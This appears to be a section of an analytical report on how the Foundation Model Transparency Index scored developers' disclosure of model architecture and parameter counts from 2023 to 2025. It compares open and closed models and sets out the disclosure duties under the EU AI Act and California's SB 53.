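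Most of the improvement by returning developers came from AI21 Labs, which gained four points, and Amazon, which gained three. Google and Stability AI gained one each, and Anthropic lost one. AI21's gain is the clearest case of new disclosure because the company kept the same flagship model, Jurassic-2, and published its first model card for it during the 2024 process. Amazon, Google and Stability AI switched models, which makes it harder to tell whether they had become more open.

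Of the eight returning developers, five had the architecture point in 2023 and probably six had it in 2024, with AI21 and Amazon gaining it and Anthropic losing it. Five or six of the newcomers also had it in 2024. The share of developers with the point therefore rose from half to more than three quarters mainly because the group of participants changed.

The newcomers IBM and Microsoft both earned the architecture point for documents that were already public, and the scorers marked neither as a new disclosure. Across the whole index, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average total score by 14.2 points. Much of this information concerned labour, computing power and usage policies. Model basics ranked near the bottom of the index's 13 main areas for new information.

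Cohere, Inflection, 01.AI, Databricks and xAI declined to take part, which may also have raised the average. If Cohere and Inflection had submitted reports and earned the same points as in 2023, the average for model basics would have been 84%, and the share of companies with the architecture point would have fallen to between 69% and 75%.

The 2024 paper suggests that scores were high because disclosing basic facts about a model serves the developer's commercial interest, since it makes the model easier and more attractive for customers to use. This is plausible for input, output, documentation and a brief description of the architecture, but less so for a detailed specification, which few customers need and competitors would find useful. The indicator did not test whether developers would publish such a specification.

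### The choice of flagship model

In 2024 each developer chose which of its models to submit as its flagship. The researchers advised developers to consider "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact". Several submitted small models with open weights and had little to lose by disclosing their architecture.

Phi-2 fits the advice poorly. It has 2.7 billion parameters, about a 65th as many as GPT-3, and Microsoft describes it as a small model meant to help the research community explore safety problems. Microsoft compares Phi-2's performance with that of other models under 10 billion parameters. It told the index that Phi-2's architecture was fully accessible on Hugging Face, where anyone could already download the files. Phi-2's score is not evidence that Microsoft would describe a large commercial model as openly.

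Mistral submitted a 7-billion-parameter model, which Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) presents as the company's "very first open model". By then the company had also released Mixtral 8x7B, a larger MoE model. It would probably have earned the architecture point for either, since it had published Mixtral's weights and number of experts. But Mistral 7B is dense, so the score does not reflect whether the company disclosed experts or active parameters.

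Hugging Face and its partners moved from BLOOMZ to StarCoder, a model for writing code. The change did not affect their model basics score, which was already perfect. It probably helped them elsewhere, as they earned all 32 points for the resources used to build StarCoder and had the highest total of any developer.

Small open models do not explain the whole increase. Among developers with closed weights, two of seven had the architecture point in 2023, and probably five or six of eight had it in 2024. But the argument had started over secrecy at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were competing to build the most capable models, not at AI21, IBM, Aleph Alpha or Writer. Two of the first three had the architecture point in 2023, and probably only Google had it in 2024. None of the three had the point for size in 2023, and probably none had it in 2024.

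The average thus rose while disclosure by the leading closed developers stayed flat or declined. Nearly every participant now had the point, so publishing a full design no longer earned a company a higher score than publishing a one-sentence description. The researchers suggested raising the thresholds of indicators that most developers satisfied. They replaced indicator 37 in the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which the average total score fell from 58 to 40.

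## Stricter indicators in 2025 and disclosure practice in 2026

The 2025 edition of the index kept only nine of the 100 earlier indicators unchanged. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers raised several thresholds because earlier editions had given points for disclosures that weren't useful, such as saying that a language model could generate text.

Five of the old model basics indicators, on input, output, components, size and architecture, became a single indicator called "basic model properties". A new one, "deeper model properties", requires a detailed description of the architecture. These two belong to a group of four called model information. The other two cover which models the developer built on, and how much time and computation the model needs for a set task.

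### What the two indicators require

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes the full wording of both. A developer must disclose all five basic properties to earn the point for them. The standards for size and architecture are essentially the same as in 2023, so the architecture description can still be incomplete. The example answer describes a text model with 70 billion parameters as an "Autoregressive (causal, decoder only) transformer language model with rotary position embeddings". Rotary position embeddings are a common way to give the attention blocks each token's position in the text.

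That example is only slightly more informative than the descriptions of Granite and Phi-2 that earned points in 2024. The indicator is stricter mainly because developers can no longer earn any points for architecture without disclosing the model's size. It still doesn't require developers of MoE models to disclose the number of active parameters.

The deeper indicator is much more demanding because the description must allow an outside organisation to "fully implement the model". Either code or a configuration file is enough. A configuration file lists the settings that software needs to build the model, such as the number of layers, the width and the number of experts.

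Disclosure that falls between the two standards earns no extra credit. If Google published a Gemini model's total and active parameter counts and its number of experts, it would earn no more than a company that gave a rounded parameter count and called its model a transformer.

### Comparing the new scores with the old

Model basics averaged 89% in 2024, and model information averaged 38% in 2025. Most of that difference comes from the new rules. Google, for example, went from five points out of six to none out of four, although it still described its architecture. A company that disclosed four of the five basic properties got four points under the old rules but gets none under the new ones.

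Applying the new test for basic properties to the old scores gives a fairer comparison, since the wording of the five requirements barely changed. Only two of ten developers, Meta and Hugging Face, would have passed in 2023. Nine or ten of 14 would have passed in 2024, and six of 13 passed in 2025.

The drop from about two thirds to just under half is mostly due to different companies taking part. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Four or five of them would have passed in 2024, and four passed in 2025. The only one that may have lost the point is Mistral, whose flagship model changed from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Mistral Medium 3. Stability AI, Microsoft and the StarCoder developers would all have passed in 2024 but were no longer in the index in 2025.

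The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers used public information to write the reports for six of the 13 companies.

### The 2025 scores

The table uses the flagship models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

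| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Basic properties | Deeper properties | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Yes | No | 3 |
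| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | No | No | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | No | No | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | No | No | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | No | No | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | No | No | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | No | No | 0 |

The yes-or-no scores follow from the totals in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All seven companies that scored in the group earned the point for naming the models they had built on, so this must have been Anthropic's only point in the group. Only IBM and Writer earned the point for time and computation. Five companies earned the deeper point, and the totals fit only if Writer was the one high scorer without it.

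Of the 13 companies, the five that earn the point for the deeper indicator are the same five that earn the point for the separate indicator on open weights. The results match because people who download weights need code or a configuration file to run them, and either one satisfies the deeper indicator. The deeper indicator would add information only if a closed developer published a full specification, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020.

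Meta earned both points although it published no technical report for Llama 4 and its total score fell from 60 to 31. Llama 4's weights were still open, so its architecture was public even though Meta disclosed less about other things. Knowing a model's complete architecture is not enough for outsiders to repeat its training, and IBM was the only company that released code for both training and running its model.

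AI21's Jamba shows why a detailed description can matter. It has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. Mamba layers keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which saves memory on long texts. Calling Jamba a transformer would leave out its main difference from GPT-3 or DeepSeek-V3.

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only closed developer to earn the basic point. Its disclosure shows that a company can reveal the size of a commercial model without releasing the weights. However, Writer had less to protect than the largest developers, since it reported that its model had cost around $7–8 million to build, a small fraction of what a system like GPT-4 cost. The 2025 paper suggests that companies selling to businesses are more open because their customers take on some of the model's risks and want to know more about it. That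 may explain Writer's score, but Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and got no points in the group.

### Why Google and OpenAI both scored zero

Google and OpenAI both received zero for basic properties, but Google disclosed more. In the answer published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google listed the inputs and outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and said that it builds on the sparse MoE transformer architecture of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Google also said that refinements to the design had made training more stable and computation more efficient, but didn't describe the refinements.

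The scorers accepted Google's disclosure of the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, but they withheld the point because Google had not disclosed the model's components or size. A parameter count alone would therefore not have been enough. Under the old rules, the same answer would have earned the architecture point.

OpenAI's answer for o3 was one sentence, which said that its o-series models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In this training, the model reasons in writing and is rewarded for good results. The answer didn't describe the architecture and was less informative than OpenAI's brief description of GPT-4. The scorers found the inputs and outputs in OpenAI's developer documentation, but nothing about size or architecture.

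Google explained some of its secrecy in its answers about training computation. It argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining the amount of computation with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data. It also said that reverse engineering could create security vulnerabilities, but gave no example of an attack that such figures would make possible.

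The concern about combining figures is mathematically sound. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so anyone who knows two of the three quantities (total operations, active parameters and tokens) can estimate the third. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would have used about 83 trillion tokens.

But this is a weak reason to withhold the parameter count when Google disclosed neither the computation nor the amount of data. The indicator would also have accepted the total number of parameters, but the calculation needs the active number, which outsiders can't derive from the total. A small risk remains because Google revealed that it trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 processors, and outsiders who learned how many groups it used and for how long could estimate the computation.

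For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic used a standard statement that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Unlike OpenAI, which had cited both competition and safety in 2023, Anthropic did not mention safety in this statement.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and described their architecture in detail. Two days later, it released GPT-5 without disclosing its size or network design.

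The model card for gpt-oss describes both models as MoE transformers. The larger one has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. It has 36 layers, a width of 2,880, and 128 experts per layer, four of which process each token. Readers can use these dimensions to check the parameter counts. Each expert has three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices, or about 25 million parameters, so all the experts together have about 115 billion. The four experts used in each layer account for 3.6 billion of the active parameters, and attention and the token tables account for most of the rest.

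OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. Unlike the router inside an MoE model, this one sends a user's whole request to a separate model. Customers can learn from this description how the product behaves, but not whether either model is dense or MoE.

OpenAI had published the large MoE design of gpt-oss along with the weights, which suggests that it did not consider such designs dangerous to publish in general. Competition is a more likely reason for its silence about GPT-5, its flagship product at the time, although it may also have had safety concerns about particular new features of that model. The gpt-oss documentation is little help in identifying those features, because OpenAI did not say how much of the design the two models shared.

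The gpt-oss models would probably have earned both architecture points, but they came too late to affect OpenAI's score because companies chose their flagship models as of May 2025. OpenAI's zero is fair for o3, but it doesn't reflect the company's practice with all its models.

### Open and closed models since the 2025 edition

Chinese developers have continued to publish full designs of very large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro again identifies the model as a sparse MoE transformer but gives no parameter count. The table compares developers' disclosures about some of the main models of 2025 and 2026. For models released in several sizes, it shows one of the largest.

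| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MoE | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China) | MoE | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MoE | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| Jamba 1.6 Large | MoE with Mamba layers | 398 billion | 94 billion | 24% |
| Qwen 3 235B | MoE | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
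| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | MoE | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Claude 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Among the open models, the active share varies by a factor of about eight.

The index has apparently not yet scored any 2026 models. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in 2026, but its scores date from 2025.

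### Disclosure to regulators and customers

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices. They must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, but the Act does not require them to publish the architecture.

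Businesses that build a model into their own products are also entitled to information about its architecture and number of parameters, subject to the Act's protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. Ordinary users and independent researchers have no such right. The only document about the model that every developer must publish is a summary of its training data.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. It includes a form that asks for a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. OpenAI's 2023 description of GPT-4 might almost have met this requirement. Under the form, authorities can ask for the total number of parameters to two significant figures, while business customers get only a range. Authorities can also ask for a description of the key design specifications,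 with a recommended length of 100 words, which is still far less than an outsider would need to build the model.

Authorities must keep the documents and any trade secrets in them confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a company has described its architecture accurately, or whether an authority has asked for the documents. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't require it.

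*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that seven of the 13 companies it scored had signed the whole Code by December 2025. Five of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, had not earned the point for basic properties. These five have agreed to give authorities facts that they withhold from the public. IBM was the only one of the five developers with open weights that had signed, but the Act applies to the others regardless.

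The Act exempts a model from the documentation duties if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about a third of that.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. These include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

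California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, doesn't require developers to disclose architecture or parameter counts. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish a report with each new model. The report must cover the types of output, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish their safety plans and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they may remove trade secrets. The law requires developers to disclose only one of the five properties in the index's basic indicator, the types of output.
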